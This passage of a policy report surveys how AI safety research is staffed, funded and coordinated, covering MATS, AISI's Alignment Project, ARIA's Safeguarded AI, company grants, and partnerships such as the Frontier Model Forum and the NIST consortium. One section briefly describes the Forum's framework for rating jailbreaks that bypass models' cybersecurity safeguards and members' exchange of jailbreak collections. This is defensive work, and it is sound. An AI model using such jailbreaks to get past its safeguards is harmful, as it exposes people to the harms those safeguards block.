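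A programme could measure its effect on careers instead of guessing. MATS finds it hard to tell in advance which of its finalists will do best, so it would lose little by filling some places by lottery among candidates with similar scores. Two years later, it could compare the jobs of those who won the lottery with the jobs of those who lost. Mentors might dislike having less choice, but they would still choose most participants if the lottery filled only a fifth of the places. In a cohort of 120, that is only 24 places, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to get meaningful results.

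### Tours of duty or permanent careers

Short tours attract people who would never accept a government career. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" because they could easily earn more in private firms, FedScoop reported. Managers who join Tech Force can take unpaid leave from their companies and keep shares they have earned but not yet received. This makes public service affordable but leaves them with a stake in their old employer's success.

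People on tours bring recent technical knowledge, and some of them stay. The eight-year effect that Linos and colleagues found suggests that a temporary placement can start a long public career. A placement also lets both sides find out whether they suit each other before making a longer commitment.

The drawback is constant recruitment. A team of 100 whose members each stay two years must hire 50 people a year, while a team whose members stay eight years must hire 12 or 13. If newcomers take three months to become useful, the first team loses about 12 years of work annually and the second about three. Federal hiring alone takes 98 days on average, according to Linos and colleagues, more than twice as long as in private companies.

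Brookings argues that tours can't replace permanent capacity, partly because officials who dislike a new method can wait for its supporters to leave. Agencies also need staff who remember why a supplier was rejected or which developer broke a promise. But permanent contracts offered little protection to people still on probation in 2025, and even long-established teams such as 18F were shut down.

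A technical institute should probably keep permanent staff in charge of its secure systems, its agreements with developers and its relations with other departments. Fixed-term tours suit specialists in testing methods that will be out of date in two years. The institute should get authority to offer these specialists permanent posts without another hiring competition, and make the offer about six months before they are due to leave, because companies will already be approaching the best of them. It should also recruit from across the political spectrum, as GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* sets out to do, so that a change of government doesn't cause most of the staff to leave.

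## Paying for research

A specialist who wants to do research without joining a government or a company usually needs a grant. Science agencies, government funds with a particular mission, charitable donors and AI companies all offer them. These funders differ in how quickly they decide, how long their grants last and which subjects they avoid.

### How much money there is

Nobody has published a reliable total for all spending on AI safety research. The most useful recent estimate, *AI safety funder bulletin* (mid-2026), covers only charitable funders and gives rough figures for 11 of them. The table shows the total of these figures and each funder's share.

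| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million |
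| Five smaller funders | $19 million | 3% | At least $30 million |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | | **About $1.8 billion** |

Some of these figures are little more than guesses. The amount for Coefficient Giving counts only the grants it has made public. The 2026 forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, doubles the money it moved in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The total also includes policy work and training, so the amount spent on research is smaller.

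Governments contribute less than foundations do. The charities' total plus AISI's $88 million and CAISI's $10 million comes to about $650 million, 85% of it from the charities. This leaves out science agencies, other countries' institutes and, most importantly, the developers' own research. Developers don't publish comparable figures for their safety spending, but they could be the largest funders, since 554 researchers costing $1 million each would match everything the charities gave in 2025.

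Charitable funding may grow much further. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from another writer's estimate that donors hold about $370 billion and could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Chuzeville then allows for hard-to-sell assets, slow giving and donations to other causes. Even the lower figure is about 20 times what the 11 funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026, so a small change in donors' priorities could change the field greatly.

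Funders may then be short of people who can choose good projects. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expects to give. The OpenAI Foundation has two, or one for every $125 million. Two people can't examine hundreds of small proposals, so the foundation will have to make very large grants, hire quickly or pay other organisations to choose projects for it.

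### What each payer offers

The table compares typical terms. The averages for Coefficient Giving and Manifund, an online platform for small grants, are their 2025 giving divided by the number of grants.

| Payer | Grant size | Time to decision | Length of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science agency, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Often $500,000 or more | About six months | Usually three to five years |
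| Mission fund: AISI's Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Planned at 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline | Up to about two years |
| Large foundation: Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million on average | No fixed timetable for invited grants | Up to five years or more |
| Small donor platform: Manifund | $26,000 on average | Sometimes days | Usually one project |
| AI company: OpenAI's 2023 grants | $100,000 to $2 million | Four weeks after the deadline | A single round |

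Science agencies suit doctoral training and research questions that take years to answer. Other academics judge the proposals, which protects against favouritism but tends to reward work that leads to papers. In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy, which paid $5 million of this, gained access to the NSF's reviewers and to academics who might never have applied to a foundation, but it had to work at the agency's pace. When a science agency is too slow or too cautious, the researchers it funds keep testing models that nobody uses any more, and the same few laboratories win each round.

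Foundations can pay for almost anything legal, including policy proposals that a government or company would avoid. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His priorities include speed limits on AI development and off-switches for AI systems. AI developers have little reason to fund research into restricting their own business. But a foundation can ignore a good subject for years because one donor finds it uninteresting.

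Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of applications. This saves strong organisations a lot of paperwork, but makes it harder for unknown researchers to get noticed. If it supplies 72% of charitable money, a researcher it rejects also has few other places to go, and others may tailor their work to its preferences to improve their chances. A funder can gauge this risk by counting how many of its grantees would survive without it.

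Small funders fill some of these gaps. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme awards about $5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $300,000, and aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. Someone who has just missed a deadline could wait five months for a decision. Small funders are also fragile. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, was in a "transitional period" in 2026 that could delay payments, and it hadn't reported on its grants for a long time. Late decisions and missing reports are often the first signs that a small fund is in trouble.

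### How the Alignment Project works

AISI's Alignment Project combines all four kinds of funding. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on alignment and control. Its original backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and Canada's AI Safety Institute. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several private funders had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

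Some backers attached conditions or gave something other than cash. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was only for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, which handled it. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Credits let academics run experiments their universities couldn't afford, but don't pay salaries. Private investors could also buy shares in companies that applied, while universities and charities received grants.

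Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the work is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It received more than 800 applications, so it would have had to assess over 100 a day to meet that date.

Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI. The sponsors had no vote on the final panel, because they might have argued for teams they had helped. This is a good arrangement because it gives newcomers expert advice without letting the adviser decide. AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and at most 7.5% of all applicants succeeded. Applicants came from 42 countries, but the winners were in only eight, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft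 join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The open call reached people outside the usual field, whom a funder might have missed by inviting only known safety researchers. One winning team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. They are also interested in what happens when designers choose what an AI remembers or forgets. Another team, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, will test a training method whose results may be easier to predict.

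A third winner, LawZero, is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest during assessment, but publishing who stepped aside from which decisions would help.

The average grant size is uncertain. AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, which would make the average about £450,000. But in February, DSIT described the £27 million as available and expected a second round, so AISI may not have committed all of it by then. Neither account separates cash from computing credits.

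### What the terms mean for researchers

AISI pays all eligible costs, which is more generous than the 80% that UKRI pays for its new university laboratories. Some of its other terms are harder on small organisations. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its progress. A charity with a year-long £450,000 project would spend £37,500 a month, and if each payment arrived a month late, it would need £75,000 of its own money to keep going. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, and it should probably do so for any small charity that asks.

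The projects are also short. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects but only 4 to 6 months for those it paid for directly. It wanted work to start about two weeks after the parties signed an agreement. At a public question session, one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit. AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetable. But few people will leave a secure post for a job that lasts six months. The grants can pay doctoral students for the length of a project but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

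Publication rights depended on who funded the project. AISI planned to decide any limits on publication case by case, and it warned that projects with private investors might involve commercially sensitive information. An academic should get these limits in writing before accepting a grant, because AISI doesn't usually negotiate its standard agreement afterwards.

The greatest weakness so far is a lack of continuity. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, applications were closed and AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the July reorganisation that abolished its parent department may have contributed. About 700 applicants who had missed the shortlist, without receiving individual feedback, now had no new round to enter. The extra £120 million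 promised in October is for AISI's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, so it could pay for another round if ministers allow it.

A small fund that opens every year may do more to keep researchers in a field than a single large funding round. AISI's smaller schemes show what this steadier system might look like. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI's *Grants* gives an expected time of 8 to 10 weeks from first application to decision.

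### ARIA and the power to stop

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, gives much more power to individuals. Each programme director designs a programme, chooses the teams and can change direction halfway through. ARIA set aside £59 million for one programme, Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to build AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety.

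A central part of the plan was a competition to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA would split £1 million among up to five teams while they prepared full proposals, then give £18 million to a single winner (ARIA, 2025). The preparation lasted three and a half months. Shortly before the final deadline, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that he would probably not choose a winner. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

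ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes the agency's decision to cancel an award worth almost a third of the Safeguarded AI programme's budget. Dalrymple recalls that it hadn't occurred to him to cancel so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple then moved the programme towards tools for proving that software is secure.

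This was probably a better decision than a conventional panel would have made. Reviewers whose job is to rank proposals tend to pick a winner, even if circumstances have changed since the call opened. But the applicants lost months of work, and the only detailed account of the decision comes from the people who made it. If Dalrymple was wrong about what companies would build, it may be years before anyone notices that the research is missing.

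The model also depends heavily on one person. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It invites applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Teams work in eight-week periods, and after each one a separate team attacks what they have built. ARIA may fund nobody in a given quarter. This freedom is useful to a funder but makes it hard for a university to plan a job around the money.

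ARIA can be this selective partly because it doesn't try to spend its whole budget. In 2025–26 it spent £152 million of the £184 million Parliament had authorised, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Many public bodies rush to spend their budgets before the financial year ends, for fear of getting less the next year. A ministry that wants a programme director to stop weak projects has to promise not to punish the resulting underspend.

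Programme directors fail when they mistake their own enthusiasm for evidence or favour people they know. Outsiders might notice that a director never cancels anything, or that every change of direction helps the same teams. An annual review by two or three experts who receive no money from the programme would catch some of this without requiring a committee to approve every grant.

### Money from AI companies

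Companies that fund research understand the latest models and can decide quickly, but their interest may not last. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. In May 2024 it disbanded the team behind the programme, so researchers who had hoped for a second round lost their main contacts at the company.

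Research funding may be more stable when companies pool it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund started with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, mainly for independent research on evaluating and attacking models. That was a small sum for companies of this size. OpenAI alone later made a gift worth about $7.5 million to the Alignment Project.

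Much corporate support comes as credits for computing or for using a model. Credits can be very valuable to researchers, but they probably cost the company less than their stated price and keep the researchers working with its products. A funder that reports cash and credits as a single total overstates how many people its support can employ.

The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. It is a non-profit, but its large stake in OpenAI ties its wealth to the company's. By mid-2026 it had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for AI safety includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of it will go to research on making models safe.

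Company funding is most useful for questions that every developer wants answered, such as how to detect a particular attack. It is poorly suited to research on whether developers should slow down, or on harms that would be expensive to fix. If a company's grants have produced no findings that are uncomfortable for it after several years, other funders should assume that it is neglecting some subjects and fund research on those subjects themselves.

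### Choosing how to give

A funder can find people it doesn't know through an open call, but applying takes a lot of time. Suppose, using invented times, that each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent three days on a short proposal and each of the 101 on the shortlist spent another 15. That comes to about 3,900 working days, or 65 for every funded project, which is why the first form should be very short. Invited grants avoid most of this waste and suit urgent work or tasks that only two or three teams can do. They fail when the funder stops meeting new people, and a falling share of first-time grantees is a sign of this. A funder could invite most of its applications and keep perhaps a quarter of its money for open calls.

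Project grants make it easy to check whether a team did what it promised, but they also encourage the team to finish that work after it has become pointless. Core funding lets an organisation change its plans, keep good staff between projects and build up a reserve, but it can also let a weak organisation survive for years on its reputation. A sensible compromise is to begin with a project grant and offer three to five years of core funding to teams that do well.

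Peer review works best for questions that will still matter in several years and for methods that other academics can judge. A programme manager works better when models are changing quickly or several teams must build parts of the same thing. Funders can combine the two, as the Alignment Project partly does, by having an expert help each applicant and a separate panel decide what to fund.

Pooling money lets researchers apply to many funders with one form. It also puts an independent body between a company and the people it supports, so OpenAI, for example, doesn't have to choose which of its critics to fund. But donors still have influence over a pooled fund. Each backer of the Alignment Project could score applications by its own criteria, so one backer's strong support might count for more than mild approval from all of them. A proposal that made several backers uncomfortable might get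 no funding. The body running a pooled fund should therefore hold some money that no donor can direct, and publish the subjects of strong proposals that it couldn't fund.

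## Sharing the work in partnerships

The backers of a pooled research fund mainly have to agree on grants. Members of a wider partnership may also have to agree on what each can say in public, who can use shared data and what happens when one leaves. Companies, governments and charities have tried several kinds of partnership on AI since 2016.

| Partnership | Who decides | Who pays | What members owe |
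|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, an open forum | A board with directors from companies and non-profits | Companies and foundations | Time and expertise |
| Frontier Model Forum, a companies' association | A board of member companies' staff | Member companies | Fees and a record of safety work |
| NIST AI Consortium, convened by government | NIST | NIST, while members cover their own work | Expertise, products, data or models |
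| National AI Research Resource pilot, shared equipment | US government agencies | The agencies, with companies giving in kind | Whatever each partner has pledged |
| Global Partnership on AI, between governments | Member governments | Mainly the governments hosting its centres | Support for shared principles |
| International network of AI institutes | The member institutes | Each member, for its own work | Nothing binding |
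| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers | Mainly Britain | Nothing beyond nominating an adviser |

### An open forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that started the Partnership on AI in September 2016. According to its *2019 Annual Report* (2020), it was founded on the premise that making AI fair, safe and inclusive is a shared responsibility. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that it had more than 100 members by October 2020, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. But these groups could not make the companies change their products.

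Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining. When it joined, it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It said it had seen no sign that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

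The members also disagreed too much to produce joint publications that were useful to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. Other members, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, had led or supported bans. The Partnership on AI published educational material on the technology and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

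Its executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the forum had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies were already making small changes, citing Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a competition to detect deepfakes. On facial recognition, she said the forum decided case by case where it could have the most effect. The forum had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies.

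Lyons had a fair point about time, but her other claims were hard to check because she wouldn't name some of the companies whose practices the forum had influenced, and the forum rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Access Now therefore couldn't show its supporters what it had achieved by staying. Two months later, *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020) announced that Lyons would leave in January. It didn't link her departure to Access Now's resignation.

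The forum continued under Rebecca Finlay, who came from CIFAR. In 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated images, audio and video, and asked the organisations that adopted it to report on how they applied it. Reporting was a better test of a company's commitment than attending meetings. By then, however, the leading developers were setting up their own association, without civil-society members, to work on the most serious risks.

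### A companies' association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and will contribute to the association. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

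The six members fund the association through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure is about $500,000 per member, very little for companies of this size. The board consists of one employee from each company. At its launch, the association promised in *Our purpose* that "over the coming months" it would set up an advisory board with a range of backgrounds. Its later description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board.

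This narrow membership has helped it produce technical guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biological risks and the security of AI agents. In November the association released a method for rating the danger of jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Assessors score the capability an attacker gains, how widely it applies, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites outside comments until 21 December. The method will be of little use unless different assessors reach similar ratings, which the association has promised to test.

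The Frontier Model Forum's most original product is a March 2025 agreement under which members share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains the terms. The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving tests or repairing their own safeguards. A company that learns how somebody broke a rival's model can use that knowledge to protect its own, but not to build a better product.

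By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information on security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The association says this led to concrete improvements but doesn't say how many. It was exploring how to share with governments and planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. Until it shares with those companies, a smaller developer may release a model with a fault that the six largest already know how to fix.

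The association also took over the AI Safety Fund, the companies' pooled research fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* had described an outside organisation as running the fund independently. That organisation announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the association began managing the fund itself. In November it awarded the second round of grants, worth more than $5.2 million. The companies may not have wanted this change, but it made the researchers who test their models less independent.

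Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now want a stronger body. They plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as modelled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and auditors' qualifications. Nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers.

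Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed a public-private regulator, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. Their working group hasn't decided whether the planned authority would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some people in the industry fear the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that build open models.

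Competition law makes this fear harder to dismiss. An agreement between companies to delay their products may restrict competition, whereas sharing information about a software flaw helps all their customers. Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks the three companies don't need an exemption to work together on safety. Lehane is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but Amodei has the better case if the companies want to agree on how fast to develop their models.

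### A consortium convened by government

In February 2024 the US government launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST. NIST said the consortium would prepare guidelines and standards to lay "the foundation for AI safety across the world". The consortium began with more than 200 organisations and grew to over 280, including developers, universities and civil-society groups. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory do joint research with outsiders. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and NIST runs the programme.

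On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the renamed body would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measuring AI, encouraging innovation and increasing adoption, and would promote the use of American technology. One of its six task groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that the consortium then hands to private standards bodies. Another works with an intelligence research agency on flaws such as leaks of sensitive information. A group on chemical and biological security is restarting, so the consortium hasn't abandoned work on the most serious risks.

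NIST's announcement said existing members must sign an amendment accepting the changes. The official notice (NIST, 2026) said only that they "may be asked" to sign one reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction". In either case, one party had changed the consortium's purpose, and a member that had joined to work on safety had to accept the new purpose or risk losing its place.

The amendment also restricts what members can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, gives the wording that members may use about the consortium and adds that "any further public statements should not be made". Members have to send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. Some limit is sensible, because a company might otherwise advertise its membership as government approval of its products. But NIST could have banned false claims of endorsement without stopping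 a university from saying that a draft standard is weak.

NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests it had largely stalled. The new rules may slow it further. Everyone who contributes, even informally, must be named in their organisation's agreement, so adding a specialist for one meeting requires an amendment. NIST also admits new members on a first-come, first-served basis, which does nothing to balance companies with their critics.

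A government convenor can bring hundreds of organisations together faster than any one of them could. It can also change the project after an election, and the members have little power to object.

### Shared equipment

In January 2024 the NSF began a pilot of the US National AI Research Resource to give academics and students compute they couldn't otherwise afford. Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, charities and other private partners joined at the start. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software over two years, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for using its models in research on safety and related subjects.

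Researchers apply for time, and the agencies choose projects and match each one with a machine or service. The first 35 projects won awards in May 2024, and several hundred have followed. This is a practical way to use spare capacity, but the supply depends on what the partners offer. A team may get time on a cloud service that doesn't suit its software, or credits to use a model when it needs chips.

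A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, with up to $35 million over five years. That could pay for staff to coordinate the resource, but for hardly any of the compute the task force planned. The pilot has shown that academics will use such a service, but Congress has not yet funded it on the scale the task force proposed.

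Nvidia has also pledged Britain computing worth $50 million a year for five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. British cloud companies will supply it, and the recipients include the BOLD and SOFAIR laboratories and Imperial College London. The government has set aside £2 million in cash for each laboratory to hire at least ten doctoral students, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Nvidia's computing could let these students run much larger experiments, though it can't pay their stipends.

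It may also tie them more closely to Nvidia. SOFAIR's director told UKRI that its open models would reduce dependence on a few model providers. But a laboratory that spends five years writing software for free Nvidia chips may find it expensive to switch suppliers. SOFAIR could limit this risk by setting aside some of its cash for other hardware and testing its software on that hardware every year.

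The UK AI Biosecurity Lab combines public money with companies' models. Google DeepMind and the life sciences company Basecamp Research will add expertise and research support to the government's £100 million and the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastern Eye. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a strategy to form new institutions outside existing departments. In October 2026 the government had not yet published details of the lab's remit or operations, so there were no results to judge.

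### Cash, credits and access

Cash can pay a salary, rent a building or be saved for an emergency. Credits entitle the holder to use a supplier's machines or models up to a stated value, usually at list price (the published price before any discount). Access is permission to use something the owner controls, such as an unreleased model. It may have no market price, and the owner can often withdraw it.

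The UK government listed money and computing separately when it invited bids for its new AI research laboratory. It offered up to £40 million in money, plus computing that it valued at "tens of millions of pounds". A combined figure would have made the laboratory's staff budget look much larger than it was.

A recipient can estimate what credits are worth to it as follows:

**Value to the recipient = face value × share used before expiry × (price it would otherwise have paid ÷ list price)**

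The table applies this to the £200 million of model credits for British biosecurity. The percentages are invented, because neither company has published the terms.

| Measure | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | The companies give the maximum | £200 million |
| Credits used | The scientists use 60% before they expire | £120 million |
| Value to the recipient | A large buyer would have paid 60% of list price | £72 million |
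| Cost to the companies | Running the models costs 30% of list price | £36 million |

Under these assumptions, a £200 million gift of credits saves the recipient £72 million and costs the companies £36 million. The £72 million overstates the benefit if the scientists would have bought less with their own money. Both sides still gain, since the recipient gets more than the companies give up. But the credits are worth less to the recipient than the government's £100 million in cash, although their nominal value is twice as large.

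The difference between face value and value to the recipient matters most when contributions determine influence. If all the credits went to the laboratory and votes were based on face value, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 67% of the votes. If votes were based on value to the recipient, the companies would have 42% and the government would keep control. It would be safer not to link votes to contributions in kind.

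Another problem is that researchers would not benefit from falling prices if the agreement fixed the price of computing at the start. If an hour on one of Nvidia's chips costs $5, $50 million buys 10 million hours, enough to run about 1,140 chips all year. At $2.50, it buys twice as much. Recipients should therefore ask for a minimum number of hours on a named type of chip, with a right to move to newer chips as they appear.

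Access needs different terms because its value depends on exactly what the owner permits. A biosecurity team with millions of pounds of credits might still be unable to run its most important tests without secure premises and model versions with fewer safeguards. It would also need a promise that a model will stay available until the study is finished, since developers retire old models as they release new ones. Even a willing developer may be unable to keep that promise, as AISI learned when the White House intervened over new American models.

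A partnership's accounts should list cash, credits and access separately. For credits, they should give the face value, the amount used and the price the recipient would otherwise have paid. Describing access is more honest than pricing it, so the accounts should state which model the recipient can use, with which safeguards, for how long and with how much notice before access is withdrawn.

### Cooperation between governments

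Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with 15 members. The OECD hosted its secretariat. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported groups of experts who wrote reports and ran projects on subjects such as data and the future of work. Members supported the OECD's principles on AI but didn't have to act on the experts' advice.

Many of the same governments were also paying for the OECD's own work on AI. In July 2024 they combined the two under the Global Partnership's name, with 44 countries taking part on equal terms. This kept the experts together and reduced duplication, but it also made the partnership harder to assess, because its results are now hard to separate from the OECD's. The members might have avoided four years of overlap if they had decided in 2020 what the new body would do that the OECD could not.

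Ten governments and the European Union founded the international network of AI institutes, and Kenya later joined. In July 2025, members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, including whether the agents leaked sensitive information or posed cybersecurity risks. When two institutes get different results, exercises like this can show whether the models behave differently in another language or the institutes' methods differ.

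Members contribute very unequally. Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million over four years (about A$7.5 million a year), and Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five. AISI spends several times as much as either. Small institutes can save a great deal by reusing AISI's methods, and in return they can test models in languages and settings that it knows less well.

The network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and AISI became its coordinator. The name leaves out the word "safety", as the American consortium's new name does. Leaving it out may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, but it could also encourage members to focus on uncontroversial measurement and avoid the question of which results should stop a release.

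The International AI Safety Report has the clearest division of authority. Governments nominate an expert panel that comments on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in. Britain has provided the secretariat. An interim report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. If more than 30 governments had voted on the text, they would probably have delayed these reports or removed unwelcome findings.

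The report relies heavily on Britain, so the writers could lose their staff if the British government withdrew its support. The other governments could reduce this risk by each paying a small share of the secretariat's costs several years in advance.

### What the agreement must settle

The Biosecurity Lab's partners may still be able to decide how to work together before the money arrives. These are reasonable starting terms for them or for anyone else setting up a partnership.

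| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | One or two tasks that an outsider could check, and who must consent to changing them |
| Voting | Who has a vote, what majority a decision needs and when a member must stand aside |
| Publication | Who can publish, a limit of perhaps 30 days for review, and a right to publish a dissent |
| Data | What members share, who sees it and what they may use it for |
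| Exit | The notice a member must give, and what happens to its staff, money, data and equipment |
| End date | When the partnership closes unless the members renew it, with a review a year earlier |

A vague purpose hurt the Partnership on AI. Access Now had joined to change how companies behaved, while Lyons put more emphasis on informing debates and helping members talk to each other. Both aims fitted the partnership's founding premise. A more specific purpose, such as getting five companies to publish tests of their facial recognition systems within a year, would have let Access Now decide earlier whether to join. The American consortium had a clear purpose, but nothing stopped NIST from changing it. Its members could have asked for six months' notice of any change and the right to finish existing projects under the old terms.

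Voting rules can stop companies from ignoring their critics, even though they can't force them to agree. A mixed partnership could require majorities of both its corporate and its civil-society members before it takes a position. This would produce fewer positions, so companies should also have a duty to respond to any recommendation backed by most of the civil-society members. Each company would have to state publicly within 60 days whether it will follow the recommendation, and why. The founding agreement should also set a date for filling the outside seats and a process for selecting who holds them. The Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board but gave outsiders no way to insist on one.

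NIST's limits on public statements show how much trouble a publication clause can cause. Partners have good reasons to review drafts for trade secrets, dangerous details and false claims of endorsement, but a review with no deadline and no limit on its grounds can become a veto. The agreement should name the permitted grounds and let the author publish if the reviewer doesn't reply in time. It should also let members add a dissent to a joint paper and require the paper to list its contributors. A published dissent on facial recognition might not have kept Access Now in the forum, but it would have given the group a public result from its membership.

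The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is a good model for sharing data. It limits what members share and how they may use it, which makes candour less risky. The Forum also warns that members will share less if sharing automatically triggers a legal duty to report. That seems right for near misses and early warnings, but after serious incidents companies might be tempted to tell one another and not the authorities. The agreement should therefore state that sharing information with members never replaces a report the law requires.

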